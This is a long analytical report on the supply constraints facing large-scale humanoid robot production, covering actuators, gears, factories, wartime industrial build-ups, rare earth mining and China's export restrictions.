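In a motor factory, a press stamps thin sheets of electrical steel into toothed rings called laminations. The factory stacks these to form the stator, with a film of insulation between them to keep wasteful currents from circulating in the steel. Machines then wind copper wire around the teeth and usually coat the coils in resin, which holds the wire still and helps heat escape. To make the rotor, the factory glues magnets around a steel ring. Many factories magnetise them only after gluing, because strong magnets snap together and pick up metal dust.

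Joint motors are often "frameless", meaning the supplier sells the stator and rotor as two bare rings, which the robot maker builds into the joint. The gap between the rings is usually well under a millimetre, so the joint's bearings have to keep them precisely centred.

Makers of electric car motors already do all of this in bulk, which is why McKinsey puts motors among the parts least likely to cause a bottleneck. The electric cars sold in 2025 had about 19.4 million permanent-magnet motors, by Alden's count, and these contained 30,100 tonnes of magnet, enough for 9 million humanoids. The number of motors is a bigger problem than the amount of material. Ten million humanoids with 22 motors each would need 220 million motors, over ten times as many as those cars had.

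A car-motor plant would need new stamping dies, smaller winding machines and new magnet fixtures to make joint motors. The small motors that move car windows, seats and steering are closer to what robots require, and their suppliers already make them in large volumes. But a motor is only one part of an actuator, and McKinsey finds that humanoid makers don't yet have an equivalent of the car industry's engine suppliers. Most robot makers design their own actuators.

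Car suppliers have started to fill this gap. McKinsey describes one that signed three deals for humanoid actuators in five months and went from no humanoid business to being a key supplier in under two years. Bosch has agreed to make motors and other parts for the German firm Neura Robotics. These deals show that car suppliers can enter the market quickly, but making millions of joints would be much harder.

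### Making gears and screws

Reducers need much finer work than motors. A machine cuts the teeth of a planetary gear into a steel blank, and a furnace hardens the steel against wear. The heat slightly distorts the gear, so a grinding machine has to correct the teeth to within a few thousandths of a millimetre. Small errors would make the joint noisy or cause backlash, a looseness that lets an arm wobble when it changes direction.

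Strain wave gears pose a different problem, because their thin steel cup has to bend thousands of times a minute without cracking. They last over 20,000 hours, according to calypsoresearch. It estimates that approving a new steel alloy for the cup takes 18 to 24 months, and that a newcomer needs about five years to match industrial quality. Part of that time is hard to shorten, since running a gear for 20,000 hours takes more than two years. Engineers can test faster by overloading the gears, but they then have to judge how well the results predict normal wear.

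Many parts of a cycloidal reducer have to fit one another exactly. *The Technical Gap in Chinese Robot Reducers*, by zanerobotics, argues that Chinese firms have found these reducers harder to master than strain wave gears, and that the Japanese firm Nabtesco still has over 53 percent of the world market for the main cycloidal type.

Making roller screws requires specialised thread grinders, and calypsoresearch reports that most of the grinders used in China come from Germany, Japan and Switzerland and take years to install and approve. At the price it gives, $1,350 to $2,700 per screw, the 14 in one Optimus would cost $19,000 to $38,000, while McKinsey gives $20,000 as the industry's long-term target for all the parts of a humanoid. Robot makers therefore have a strong reason to find cheaper screws or design around them.

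China makes most of the world's humanoids and magnets, but its robot industry relies on foreign machine tools. *New Gains in PRC Robotics Software & Hardware* (Cheung, 2025) reports that Chinese firms name these tools as a constraint. If every gear maker tried to expand at once, the firms that build grinding machines would have to expand first, and they also need skilled workers and precise parts.

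Denain and Rivière are more optimistic. They point out that reducers need tolerances in micrometres, whereas computer chips need nanometres, and that gear makers can work without clean rooms. They also expect Chinese firms to invest heavily in reducers and accept low profits, as they did with solar panels and batteries. On current plans, they expect reducer output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030. If demand suddenly rose by a very large amount, they think output could grow 10- to 30-fold.

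Some evidence suggests that gear supply can grow quickly. Michael, in *24 Fun Facts about Industrial Robotics*, notes that Harmonic Drive Systems, the largest maker of strain wave gears, is running its plants at half capacity. It has about 35 percent of the market, according to calypsoresearch, so it could raise world output by about a third without building new plants. Michael also reports that the Chinese firm Leaderdrive supplied 13 percent of the precision reducers at the robot maker Universal Robots in 2018 and 31 percent in 2019. Leaderdrive's new plant in Suzhou, which is large by the industry's standards, should make 500,000 strain wave gears a year, enough for only about 36,000 robots with 14 gears each.

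A 30-fold increase in three years would require output to double about every seven months. If newcomers need five years, nearly all of that growth would have to come from firms that already make good reducers. A tenfold increase over the same period, with output doubling about every eleven months, is more plausible. Buyers in a hurry could also accept gears that wear out sooner. A gear that lasted 5,000 hours could run continuously for about seven months, which might be enough for a buyer who valued the work highly. But replacements would use up gears that could have gone into new robots.

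### Do reducers hold back Western robot makers?

In *The State of Industrial Robotics* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026), Amelia Michael and Emerson Alden found that Japanese and European firms have about 85 percent of the market for traditional industrial robots, and that robot makers can buy most major components outside China. Alden concludes from this work, in *The robot boom has a magnet problem*, that precision reducers "do not bottleneck the Western robotics supply chain."

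This finding is compatible with Denain and Rivière's, despite the apparent conflict, because Michael and Alden looked at where Western firms can buy gears today. Nearly all robot makers used to get their precision reducers from two Japanese companies, Harmonic Drive Systems and Nabtesco, so a Chinese embargo would disrupt the supply of gears far less than that of magnets. Denain and Rivière looked at what would happen if robot production grew many times over. Ten million humanoids would need 220 million reducers, 13 times what the world makes, so changing suppliers would not make up the shortfall.

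Western firms pay more, however. SemiAnalysis' *America Is Missing The New Labor Economy* estimates that building the same robot arm costs about 2.2 times as much in the United States as in China. Michael and Alden also find that Chinese component makers are much cheaper than their rivals and are expanding fast. China already makes most of the world's actuators, counting all kinds, including the small ones in cars and cameras, according to Core Memory's *This Is Why America Can't Have Robots And Other Nice Things*. If Western robot makers switched to Chinese gears to save money, they would lose their current protection against an embargo.

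McKinsey disagrees with Denain and Rivière about which parts are the problem. It expects the worst shortages in roller screws, strain wave gears, and force sensors that technicians must calibrate carefully. It considers cycloidal reducers easier to scale, although they have one of the lowest ceilings in Denain and Rivière's count. McKinsey's ranking reflects how hard it is to expand a part's production, while the count covers only current output. The difficulty of expanding matters more in a rapid build-up, because a part with half the output of another is only one doubling behind, while a part whose output takes twice as long to double falls further behind every year. Roller screws could therefore become a worse bottleneck than planetary gears, even though current output of roller screws would supply three times as many robots.

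McKinsey also describes a vicious circle. Suppliers won't build dedicated production lines while orders are small, and orders stay small because parts made in small batches are expensive. The parts for one humanoid now cost between $30,000 and $150,000. A demand shock would break this circle by giving suppliers years of large orders. But McKinsey argues that suppliers also need stable designs and common standards before they will invest on a large scale, and a sudden boom might make designs change even faster. A government or a very rich company could solve this problem by choosing one design and paying for the tooling itself.

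### Assembly plants

Robot makers also need factories to assemble the parts. Denain and Rivière use Tesla's car plant in Shanghai as their main example, because assembling a humanoid is fairly similar to assembling a car. Tesla went from breaking ground to trial production there in eight months. Most Chinese factories take 10 to 12 months, but Denain and Rivière think 6 to 9 would be realistic if money were not a constraint. In most Western countries, a similar plant takes two years or more. Converting an existing car plant is quicker, and they estimate it would take 6 to 10 months in the United States. Ford took 8 to 10 months to convert a 3-million-square-foot plant in Louisville to electric cars.

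The floor area estimate is based on RoboFab, which has 70,000 square feet and a target of 10,000 humanoids a year. The estimate assumes RoboFab reaches only 60 percent of this target, or about 0.09 robots per square foot a year. At that rate, making ten million robots a year would take about 110 million square feet (10 square kilometres), or roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas.

RoboFab is a poor guide by itself, since it has never produced close to 6,000 robots a year. At its current output, making ten million robots would take between 1.4 and 4.7 billion square feet of factory space. Car plants are better evidence, and they make about 0.1 vehicles per square foot. The world makes around 90 million vehicles a year, so at that density about an eighth of the industry's floor space could assemble ten million humanoids. This estimate covers only assembly, and the gear and motor makers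 would need new plants too.

Denain and Rivière estimate that building the 20 plants would take about 40,000 workers and running them another 40,000 to 120,000. The second figure may be too low. Agility plans to employ 500 people at RoboFab, and at the same number of workers per square foot, 110 million square feet would need nearly 800,000. Denain and Rivière note that large plants should need fewer people per robot. But even 800,000 would be under one percent of China's manufacturing workforce, so a lack of workers probably wouldn't stop a country that had made robots a national priority.

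### What the world could build by 2030

Denain and Rivière combine these constraints in a scenario where demand suddenly soars at the end of 2027, when they expect output to have reached about 200,000 humanoids a year. Manufacturers would spend much of 2028 building factories, which leaves about two years of rapid growth. They think 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030. They call 5 to 10 million plausible if reducer makers expand aggressively and several rounds of new factories open on time. More than 15 million would require unusually good luck, and probably robots with simple hands. Their separate estimate, based on wartime growth rates, is 10 to 30 million.

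The figures for 2026 fit this scenario so far. Counts from Counterpoint and IDC for the first half of the year imply an annual rate of 44,000 to 50,000 humanoids in about April. If output doubles every nine months from then, it will reach 220,000 to 250,000 a year by the end of 2027. We can't tell from these figures whether demand will then soar, because that depends on how much useful work the robots can do.

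Even if factories built ten million humanoid robots a year, magnets would probably not be the main limit worldwide, though they could be for robot makers cut off from Chinese supplies.

The 2030 range could be too high because the ceilings behind it count the entire supply of each part as available to humanoids. Humanoid makers could outbid many other buyers, but taking reducers from the makers of industrial arms would slow the factories that need those arms to build cars, motors and humanoids.

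The estimate could also be too low. Denain and Rivière assume that human engineers, managers and workers run the whole build-up, and leave out robots that help build more robots. Advanced AI could redesign a joint around whatever parts were available, find suppliers and plan thousands of production lines at once. It would have much less effect on how long concrete takes to set or how long a gear has to run to show whether it lasts. The estimate is therefore most useful for the first two or three years after a shock, when there are still too few capable robots to add much to the workforce.

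Humanoids are also among the harder robots to build in large numbers. For quadrupeds, which need fewer reducers, Denain and Rivière's central estimate is 8 to 15 million a year by the end of 2030. For drones, they consider 100 to 200 million a year achievable and 300 to 500 million ambitious but possible. A typical drone's motors drive its propellers directly, without gears, and Ukrainian workshops have shown that small producers can make drones in large numbers without purpose-built factories. A gear shortage that limited humanoids to a few million a year would barely affect drone production.

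## Historical cases: how fast industries have grown under pressure

Denain and Rivière also estimated humanoid output for 2030 from wartime production. They measured how much faster the production of tanks, planes and other goods grew once a war made them urgent, and applied the same speed-up to robots. This method, which ignores gears and factories, gives 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, well above the 5 to 10 million they call plausible when they account for parts and factories.

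### Six wartime shocks

They measure growth by the yearly multiplier, the factor by which output grows in a typical year. A multiplier of 1 means no growth, and 2 means output doubles every year. The table shows their multipliers before and after each shock, the ratio between the two, and the doubling time implied by the later multiplier.

| Case | Before | After | Ratio | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
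| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 | 5 months |
| Small attack drones worldwide, Ukraine war | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 | 30 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 16 months |

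Denain and Rivière conclude that shocks raised the multiplier by a factor of about 1.4 to 2.2 in the most comparable cases. Rubber and drones fall outside that range. Rubber grew so fast partly because it started from almost nothing. The drone figure covers the whole world, so it presumably includes a large civilian trade that the war hardly affected. Production for the war began in small workshops and rose to more than two million drones a year.

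For example, output of quadruped robots has been doubling every 10 months, or growing 2.3-fold a year. A shock that multiplied this yearly growth factor by 1.4 would raise it to 3.2, and one that multiplied it by 2.2 would raise it to 5.1. Output would then double every five to seven months, close to the five to eight months that Denain and Rivière give.

The humanoid estimate assumes that output is 200,000 robots a year at the end of 2027 and doubles every nine months, which is an annual growth multiplier of about 2.5. The shock raises this multiplier to between 3.5 and 5.5. Three years of growth at those higher rates would give 9 to 34 million robots a year, in line with the estimate's rounded range.

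The result depends heavily on which cases seem comparable. The same calculation gives about 5 million humanoids a year with the ratio for drones and over 300 million with the ratio for rubber, far more than today's rare earth supply could support. It is also doubtful that the ratio should carry over to humanoids. Apart from American tanks, these industries were growing slowly or not at all before the shock, so they had plenty of room to speed up, whereas humanoid makers already more than double their output every year. If humanoid output instead grew at the rates in the "after" column, it would reach between half a million and 20 million a year, with the rate for fighter planes giving 4.4 million.

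Timing explains much of the gap between the two estimates for 2030. The historical method assumes three full years of wartime growth, but robot makers would spend much of 2028 building factories. If output stayed flat that year and then grew 3.5- to 5.5-fold annually, it would reach only 2.5 to 6 million by the end of 2030. If output kept doubling every nine months during 2028 and then grew at the same rates, it would reach 6 to 15 million. The American wartime industries had a head start because they had begun to expand well before the country entered the war.

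### Car makers and bombers

In 1940 American mechanics still built aircraft largely by hand. *The Production Record*, a chapter of the official history of the US Army Air Forces, puts that year's output at about 13,000 aircraft, fewer than half of them military. In 1944 the industry made over 96,000 military planes, nearly 16 times the 1940 military total. Because the planes were also much bigger, output by weight rose 45-fold, doubling about every nine months for four years.

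The build-up looks slower when measured from the decision to expand. President Roosevelt called for 50,000 planes a year in May 1940. According to *Expansion of Aircraft Production*, another chapter of the same history, none of the new combat-plane factories authorised after that June had produced a plane when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, and none reached full production before 1943. Production in the first year of the war relied mainly on older plants. Many of these had expanded to fill British and French orders, and that earlier expansion may have brought the American peak forward by as much as a year.

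Some of the delay came from companies protecting their commercial interests rather than from construction. In the summer of 1940 Congress cut the permitted profit on aircraft contracts to 8 percent, and manufacturers refused to sign. They also wanted to write off new plants against tax in five years instead of 16 to 20. The government managed to order only 343 combat planes in 100 days. It then gave way on both points and eventually paid for 89 percent of the $3.8 billion invested in aircraft plants. Aircraft companies also resisted bringing in car makers, whom they feared as future competitors, and the car makers were reluctant to stop making cars.

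In April 1941, Ford broke ground on its Willow Run plant in Michigan, where it planned to build B-24 bombers the way car makers built cars. The B-24 had 1,225,000 parts and required more than 30,000 stamping dies, which the Ann Arbor District Library equates to eight or nine changes of car model. Ford's engineers also had to redraw the plane, because the existing drawings covered only about 80 percent of it and left out details that experienced aircraft workers knew by heart.

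Parts of Willow Run began production in September 1941, according to The Henry Ford's *Willow Run Bomber Plant*, a museum history, but the plant did not produce its first B-24 until September 1942. In February 1943, the Evening Post's *Plane Production at New U.S. Plants* (1943) quoted Senator Harry Truman, whose committee was investigating war production, as saying there was "virtually no production" there. The Northern Advocate's *Delay In Willow Run Production* (1943) reported that members of the committee blamed design changes and a shortage of workers. More than 10,000 employees had left since the previous summer, about half of them for the armed forces. Design changes were especially disruptive for Ford because it had built a fixed assembly line and thousands of dies around one version of the plane.

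Ford then handed some of the work to other manufacturers, and production rose sharply. SlashGear's *Which Planes Did Ford Make During WW2* counts 6,792 complete bombers and 1,893 kits of parts by June 1945. But by the time the plant was running well, the Army wanted larger bombers. Car makers did better with engines, building more than half of the 800,000 the country produced during the war. Even for engines, only about a tenth of Ford's existing tools suited the job.

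As the aircraft industry grew, it faced one shortage after another. A shortage of machine tools held up production until the end of 1942, and a new bomber plant in Omaha had only half of its tools on the date it was due to be fully equipped. Aluminium then ran short until the summer of 1943, partly because planners had underestimated how much they would need. Managers were scarce throughout. The five leading airframe makers employed an average of 3,500 people each in 1938 and over 100,000 in 1943, and according to a study cited in *The Production Record*, the time needed to build up management was one of the main limits on growth. Floor space was less of a constraint, since the new plants at Tulsa, Fort Worth, Kansas City and Omaha were running at 20 percent of capacity or less in December 1942.

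The pressure to deliver complete planes also led the government and its suppliers to neglect spare parts. By the summer of 1941 the Air Corps was taking apart about a fifth of its new planes to keep others flying. A rush to build robots could easily repeat this mistake, and the number of robots built would then overstate the number at work.

### Replacing natural rubber

Synthetic rubber is the closest of the six cases to a rare earth shortage, because the United States lost a material and had to build an industry to replace it. Field (2025) recounts in *The World War II U.S. Rubber Famine* how Japan's conquest of Southeast Asia in early 1942 cut off 97 percent of the country's natural rubber supply. The stockpile peaked that April at 634,000 long tons (a long ton is 1,016 kilograms), enough for about ten months at the 1941 rate of use.

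Chemists already knew how to make a substitute. The main type of synthetic rubber, GR-S, was three parts butadiene to one part styrene. Chemical companies already sold styrene, but butadiene had no other commercial use, so hardly anyone made it. Manufacturers could make it from alcohol in fairly simple plants, or from petroleum by-products, which were cheaper in the long run but required processes nobody had tried on a large scale. Standard Oil of New Jersey drew up the original programme and based it entirely on petroleum.

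In November 1940, the US government planned to make 100,000 tons of synthetic rubber a year. Jesse Jones, who controlled the funding, cancelled the plan three months later because he thought the plants too expensive. He later agreed to a smaller programme, but construction had not started on any butadiene plants when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. In January 1942, officials set a target of 400,000 tons a year, and by April they had doubled it.

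Construction went quickly once it began. At Institute, West Virginia, the first butadiene unit started up in under ten months and the rubber-making units in seven, according to the West Virginia Encyclopedia. Nearly 7,000 people worked there around the clock in 12-hour shifts. Institute made its butadiene from alcohol. The three largest plants that made it from petroleum did not open until 1944, and they consistently produced less than they were designed to. Field calculates that the alcohol plants supplied three-quarters of all butadiene up to June 1944.

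PSLC, an educational site about polymers, gives output of GR-S synthetic rubber as 3,721 tons in 1942, 182,259 in 1943, 670,268 in 1944 and 756,042 in 1945. Output grew 49-fold in 1943, less than fourfold in 1944 and 13 percent in 1945. In 1944 the plants made 86 percent as much rubber as the whole country had used in 1941. Growth was fastest when the first plants opened and slowed once they were running at capacity. A new magnet industry would probably follow the same pattern.

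Until then, Americans had to use less rubber, and consumption fell by half in 1942. That September, Roosevelt's Rubber Survey Committee recommended petrol rationing and a national speed limit of 35 miles an hour. Petrol was plentiful, but these measures were meant to save tyres, which lasted about four times as long at 35 miles an hour as at 65.

Synthetic rubber was also an imperfect substitute. Manufacturers had to blend it with natural rubber in almost everything, and heavy truck and aircraft tyres could contain none of it. The blends took longer to mill and needed up to a third more labour, so milling capacity limited production for most of 1944. By the end of that year, the natural rubber stockpile had shrunk to 94,000 tons while synthetic rubber that nobody could use was piling up. A dysprosium substitute that worked in most motors but not in the hottest could cause similar trouble.

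Field estimates that building and running the synthetic plants cost over $2.1 billion, about as much as the Manhattan Project, while buying and storing the same amount of natural rubber before the war would have cost $780 million. Stockpiling would probably have cost more than that, because the estimate assumes the United States could have bought another 1.3 million tons, more than a year's imports, without driving up the price. Field argues that the rubber shortage helped make an invasion of France almost impossible in 1943, though a wartime official claimed that it had delayed no military operation. If Field is right, a shortage of only two or three years limited what the world's largest industrial power could do with its army.

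### Growth in peacetime

In peacetime, even very successful industries have usually grown more slowly. The world installed about 17 gigawatts of solar panels in 2010 and about 600 in 2024, so yearly installations doubled roughly every 2.7 years. Electric car sales rose from about half a million in 2015 to 21 million in 2025, doubling every 1.9 years. Demand for their batteries roughly tripled between 2021 and 2024.

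Growth in some years was much faster than these averages. Solar installations grew by more than 80 percent in 2023, and electric car sales more than doubled in 2021. Subsidies helped both industries, but neither had buyers who would pay almost any price, as buyers of a robot that could replace several workers might. Peacetime rates are therefore a reasonable guide to how fast robots will spread if they improve gradually, but are probably too low if they improve suddenly.

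Solar panel makers also ran short of a key material in the mid-2000s: polysilicon, the purified silicon in most solar cells. Its spot price rose from around $30 a kilogram to over $400 in 2008. Panel makers responded by cutting thinner wafers and outbidding chip makers, and solar output kept growing fast. Meanwhile, chemical companies built new plants, and by the end of 2009 the price had fallen below $100. Silicon is far more abundant than dysprosium, but the bottleneck was purification, as it often is with rare earths.

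### A billion robots from car plants?

The highest estimates assume that car factories could be converted to make robots. Benjamin Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* (January 2025) compares the two products by weight. The world makes about 90 million cars a year at roughly 1,500 kilograms each, or 135 billion kilograms. A humanoid weighs about 80 kilograms. If the converted plants were half as efficient per kilogram, they could make about 840 million robots a year. Todd rounds this to a billion and thinks it might be possible in under five years.

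In a comment on *Once robots can do physical jobs*, a discussion of the estimate on the forum LessWrong, the forecaster and former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo guessed that people could reach a billion robots a year in about five years if they treated it like the Second World War, with output growing tenfold each year from 10,000. He thought it would take about one year with superintelligent AI directing everything. Todd replied that tenfold growth for five years in a row was more than the wartime industries had managed. Tenfold yearly growth would multiply output by 10,000 in four years, while American aircraft output by weight grew 45-fold.

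Other commenters doubted that weight was the right measure, because a humanoid has many more joints and motors per kilogram. Todd accepted that this might halve the estimate. The shortage of gears suggests a much larger correction. A billion humanoids a year would need about 1,300 times as many reducers as Denain and Rivière think the world makes. Reaching that in five years would require output to double every six months. Car makers cut and grind enormous numbers of gears for gearboxes and could adapt some of their machines to make planetary reducers, but they have no comparable experience with the thin, flexible cups of strain wave gears.

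A reader of Todd's article objected that factories are rarely the bottleneck, since each car plant depends on several layers of suppliers. That fits Willow Run, where Ford had the building long before it could produce bombers steadily. People will also keep wanting cars, though Todd points out that converting half the plants would still produce half a billion robots.

At Morgan Stanley's figure of 2 kilograms of lithium carbonate per robot, making a billion robots a year would take about one and a half times the world's 2024 lithium output. Some of the objections are too pessimistic, including one suggestion that this many robots would need ten times the world's production.

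Todd thinks growth would take far longer if car plants weren't converted to build robots, because going from 10,000 robots to a billion takes 17 years even if output doubles every year. Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* gives a similar range of 10 to 20 years from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion cheap, easily repaired robots. Building a billion in five years seems very unlikely with human managers and workers. Converted car plants could plausibly assemble tens of millions, but only if joint production kept up.

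### Mines and separation plants

Mines take much longer to open than factories. The IEA found in 2021 that large mines opened over the previous decade had taken more than 16 years, on average, from discovery to first production. S&P Global puts the average for American mines at 29 years, though very few have opened recently.

In the IEA's breakdown, exploration and feasibility studies took about 12 years of this time, and planning and building took about four. A mining company typically drills in stages, raises money for each stage, applies for permits, and stops work whenever prices fall. A government that waived permits and guaranteed a price could avoid much of the waiting, especially at deposits that geologists have already mapped. It would still need several years to build the mine and get the chemistry right for that particular ore.

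The Lynas case shows how funding problems and local opposition can delay a separation plant. Lynas began mining its Australian deposit, Mount Weld, around 2007, though geologists had known about it for decades. The company started building a plant in Malaysia the next year, lost its funding in the financial crisis, and later faced protests and lawsuits over radioactive waste. The plant made its first products in early 2013 and needed several more years to run near capacity.

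The rare-earth mine at Mountain Pass, California, opened quickly, but reviving it took much longer. Prospectors found the ore in 1949, and mining had begun by 1952. The mine closed in 2002 after waste-water leaks and cheap Chinese competition. Its next owner, Molycorp, spent over a billion dollars on new plant but went bankrupt in 2015, when prices had collapsed and the plant still did not work properly. MP Materials restarted the mine around 2018 but did not produce separated NdPr there until 2023, even though much of the equipment was already in place.

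Adapting a working plant can be much quicker. In 2024 Lynas announced that it would alter part of its Malaysian plant to separate dysprosium and terbium, and it made its first dysprosium oxide in May 2025. The quantities are small, but the project took only about a year.

China's own rise took decades, although its output grew quickly from the start. Chinese rare earth production increased by about 40 percent a year between 1978 and 1989, and by 2000 China mined nearly 90 percent of the world total. Its largest deposit, Bayan Obo, was already an iron mine, so the rare earths were dug up with the iron ore. Chinese chemists had also worked out in the 1970s how to design separation plants by calculation, which saved years of trial and error, and the government tolerated severe pollution. Growth has been slower since. The official mining quota rose from 120,000 tonnes in 2018 to 270,000 in 2024,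 and part of that increase probably reflects illegal mining that became legal.

Heavy rare earth production has grown faster in Myanmar, where miners can start leaching a hillside with little more than pipes, chemicals and plastic-lined ponds. Chinese imports of rare earths from Myanmar more than doubled between 2021 and 2023. Miners did not wait for environmental permits, and the mining has poisoned streams and stripped forests.

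Output of some other metals has grown even faster. World lithium output nearly tripled between 2020 and 2024, after prices had risen about tenfold. During the Second World War, while German submarines were sinking ships that carried bauxite (aluminium ore), miners in Arkansas raised their output of it from under half a million tons in 1940 to about six million in 1943. They already knew where the ore was, and it lay close to the surface.

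Making a billion humanoids a year would require ten to twelve times the current supply of magnet rare earths. That expansion would take about nine years at lithium's recent pace, seven at China's early pace and three at the pace of wartime bauxite. Three years is too optimistic because rare earths also need complicated separation plants. Seven may be optimistic too, because China's early growth started from a tiny industry. Roughly seven to ten years seems possible for a determined effort with few legal obstacles. Slow mine development would not necessarily slow everything else, since an economy can build many mines at once.

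### Are these cases a fair sample?

People remember the build-ups that succeeded, so averages drawn from tanks, fighters and synthetic rubber probably overstate how fast a typical emergency programme grows. Those averages leave out failures. The same aircraft programme paid over $23 million for a plant in New Orleans that delivered two planes before the war ended. The rubber emergency also produced a plan to grow guayule, a desert shrub that contains rubber. Guayule takes four years to mature, and farmers ploughed most of it under before it yielded much.

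Wartime governments also had powers that few have in peacetime. In January 1942 the US government ordered whiskey distillers to switch 60 percent of their capacity to industrial alcohol, and soon afterwards it stopped civilian car production. ICIS's *History of the synthetic rubber industry* (2008) describes rubber companies sharing their patents and running plants for the government. Gear makers would be reluctant to share their methods with rivals unless a government forced them to or paid them very well. China's government could probably get them to share more easily than most governments could.

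On the other hand, a robot that could do most manual work might be worth more to its buyers than any of these products, and would attract more money. In past emergencies, industries also had to rely on human managers and workers, who were often scarce. The aircraft industry's workforce grew about twentyfold in four years, and so many people left that in 1942 companies had to hire 2,100 workers for every 1,000 they added.

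Advanced AI could help with both problems even before there were many robots. Forethought estimates that AI direction of human labour could raise physical output about tenfold. It assumes that individual workers would become twice as productive, better-run firms would triple output, and people who lost office jobs would double the manual workforce. A tenfold gain spread over three years would multiply output by an extra 2.2 each year, about the same boost as American fighter production got. These are rough guesses, and output could rise that much only if the supply of materials did too. Better management might have prevented the missing drawings at Willow Run and the shortage of spare parts, but it could not have sped up the growth of guayule.

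## Export cut-offs: what happened when China restricted rare earths

China has suddenly restricted rare earth exports twice, and both cases show how manufacturers elsewhere cope. In September 2010, shipments to Japan reportedly stopped for about two months. In April 2025, China began requiring licences for heavy rare earths and the magnets that contain them, and by May its magnet exports had fallen by almost three-quarters. Most factories recovered within months both times, but China remained the main supplier.

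### Japan in 2010

The first episode began when a Chinese fishing boat collided with Japanese coastguard vessels in disputed waters and Japan detained the captain. Traders soon reported that Chinese ports had stopped loading rare earths bound for Japan. Sanderson notes that Beijing never formally acknowledged an embargo, and Amy King and Shiro Armstrong of the Australian National University argued in 2013 that Japan's import figures don't clearly show one. Shipments were moving again by late November.

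In July 2010, before the embargo, China had already cut its export quota for the year to about 30,000 tonnes, 40 percent less than in 2009. The quota applied to every country. The price of dysprosium oxide rose from $91 a kilogram in January 2009 to a peak of $2,377 in August 2011, about nine months after shipments to Japan had resumed, so the quota and the hoarding that followed probably raised prices more than the embargo did.

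Japanese firms got through the autumn of 2010 partly by using up their stocks. Over the next two years, glass polishers and oil refiners cut their use of the cheaper rare earths, and magnet makers learned to use less dysprosium. Smuggling also added to the supply. In a 2012 white paper, the Chinese government reported that foreign customs offices recorded 36 percent more rare earths arriving from China in 2008 than Chinese customs recorded leaving, and that the gap was much wider in 2011. By 2012 legal exports used only about half of the quota, so it no longer limited buyers. The US Geological Survey's average price for dysprosium oxide fell to about $540 a kilogram in 2013 and $200 in 2016.

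New mines came too late to help much. Japan's state minerals agency, JOGMEC, put $250 million into Lynas in 2011, but by the time the company's Malaysian plant started up, the price of dysprosium had fallen by more than half.

The political scientists Eugene Gholz and Llewelyn Hughes argue in *Market structure and economic sanctions* (2021) that this kind of market adjustment removed most of the cut-off's effect. China supplied nearly all of the world's rare earths, but many buyers and many Chinese sellers could profit by getting around the restrictions.

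But the fall in prices helped bankrupt Molycorp and left Lynas dependent on Japanese support. Sanderson finds that China's share of mining has shrunk over the past decade while its share of refining and magnet-making has grown. Japan has diversified more successfully than any other country, yet it still depends on China for high-purity dysprosium and terbium, and about 76 percent of Japan's rare earth imports came from China in January 2026. Gholz and Hughes explain well why Japanese industry kept running in 2010, but the companies that adapted were trying to keep producing as cheaply as possible, and once prices fell, that usually meant buying from China again.

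### The licences of April 2025

On 4 April 2025, two days after the United States announced sweeping tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium. The rules also covered alloys and magnets containing these metals but left out neodymium and praseodymium.

Chinese magnet exports fell to 1,239 tonnes in May, 73.4 percent less than a year earlier, according to S&P Global (2026). GlobalCapital's *China turns critical minerals into a battleground as US panic-buys* reports that Ford halted production at one plant, and that a shortage of rare earth products forced several European firms to pause operations. General Motors had signed a contract with a non-Chinese magnet supplier in 2023, but this did not fully protect it. An industry executive told Sanderson that a ship carrying magnets to the company had to turn back mid-voyage.

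Factories stopped so quickly because many manufacturers order parts to arrive just before they need them. Most also recovered quickly, and for most buyers of finished magnets, the licences meant a delay of a few months. In September, China exported 5,774 tonnes of magnets, according to Freight News' *Rare earth magnet exports shrink, stoking supply chain fears*, and its exports for the whole year were higher than in 2024. British imports of Chinese magnets fell to 59 tonnes in June, from over 100 a year earlier, but rose 8 percent over the whole year.

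The delay also affected robot makers. In April 2025 Elon Musk complained that the block on magnets had affected production of Tesla's Optimus, according to Tom's Hardware's *Tesla's robotics ambitions rest on the knife-edge of US-China trade relations*. Tesla had to apply for a licence, and Musk said Chinese officials wanted an assurance that the magnets were not for military use. Tesla's problem was getting permission, not a worldwide shortage. The company has made only several hundred Optimus prototypes, which would need a few tonnes of magnets at most, and even in May China exported enough magnet material for about 380,000 humanoids.

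Production of humanoid robots kept growing rapidly under the new rules, both in China and at smaller Western firms such as Figure. Chinese makers dominate the market, but they were already far ahead before April 2025, so the licences do not explain their lead.

The tariffs may not have been China's only reason for introducing licences. Sanderson points out that the new rules came a month after the fighting in Myanmar had cut China's imports of heavy rare earths, and suggests that Beijing may have wanted to keep scarce metal at home. The licences also give China information, because applicants have to say who will use the material and for what. A foreign company that wanted to build a million robots would have to reveal a good deal about its plans.

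### Magnets for sale, but not the metal

Since 2025, China has restricted exports of the metals used to make magnets more tightly than exports of finished magnets. Its exports of dysprosium oxide fell to zero in May 2025, and exports of the controlled elements declined over the year while magnet exports grew. Foreign magnet makers therefore struggle to buy Chinese dysprosium, though foreign robot makers can usually buy Chinese magnets.

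The United States has received less of both. Silverado Policy Accelerator, a Washington think tank that tracks trade, found that China exported more magnets in January and February 2026 than in the same months of the two previous years. The European Union took 44 percent of them, while shipments to the United States were 22 percent lower than a year earlier. American buyers made up part of the loss with magnets from Japan, Europe and Southeast Asia, but the total weight of US magnet imports in the first half of 2026 was still below its 2024 level, Silverado reported in August.

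Shipments of controlled compounds and metals to the United States have fallen much further. They averaged 19.3 tonnes a month from November 2025 to September 2026, 75 percent less than before the controls, according to *Can price floors fund rare earth projects beyond China?* (2026). This drop is a poor guide to motor supply, though. Silverado Policy Accelerator's *China's Global Exports of Rare Earths* (2026) reports that these shipments had always been mostly yttrium and lutetium, which magnet makers hardly use.

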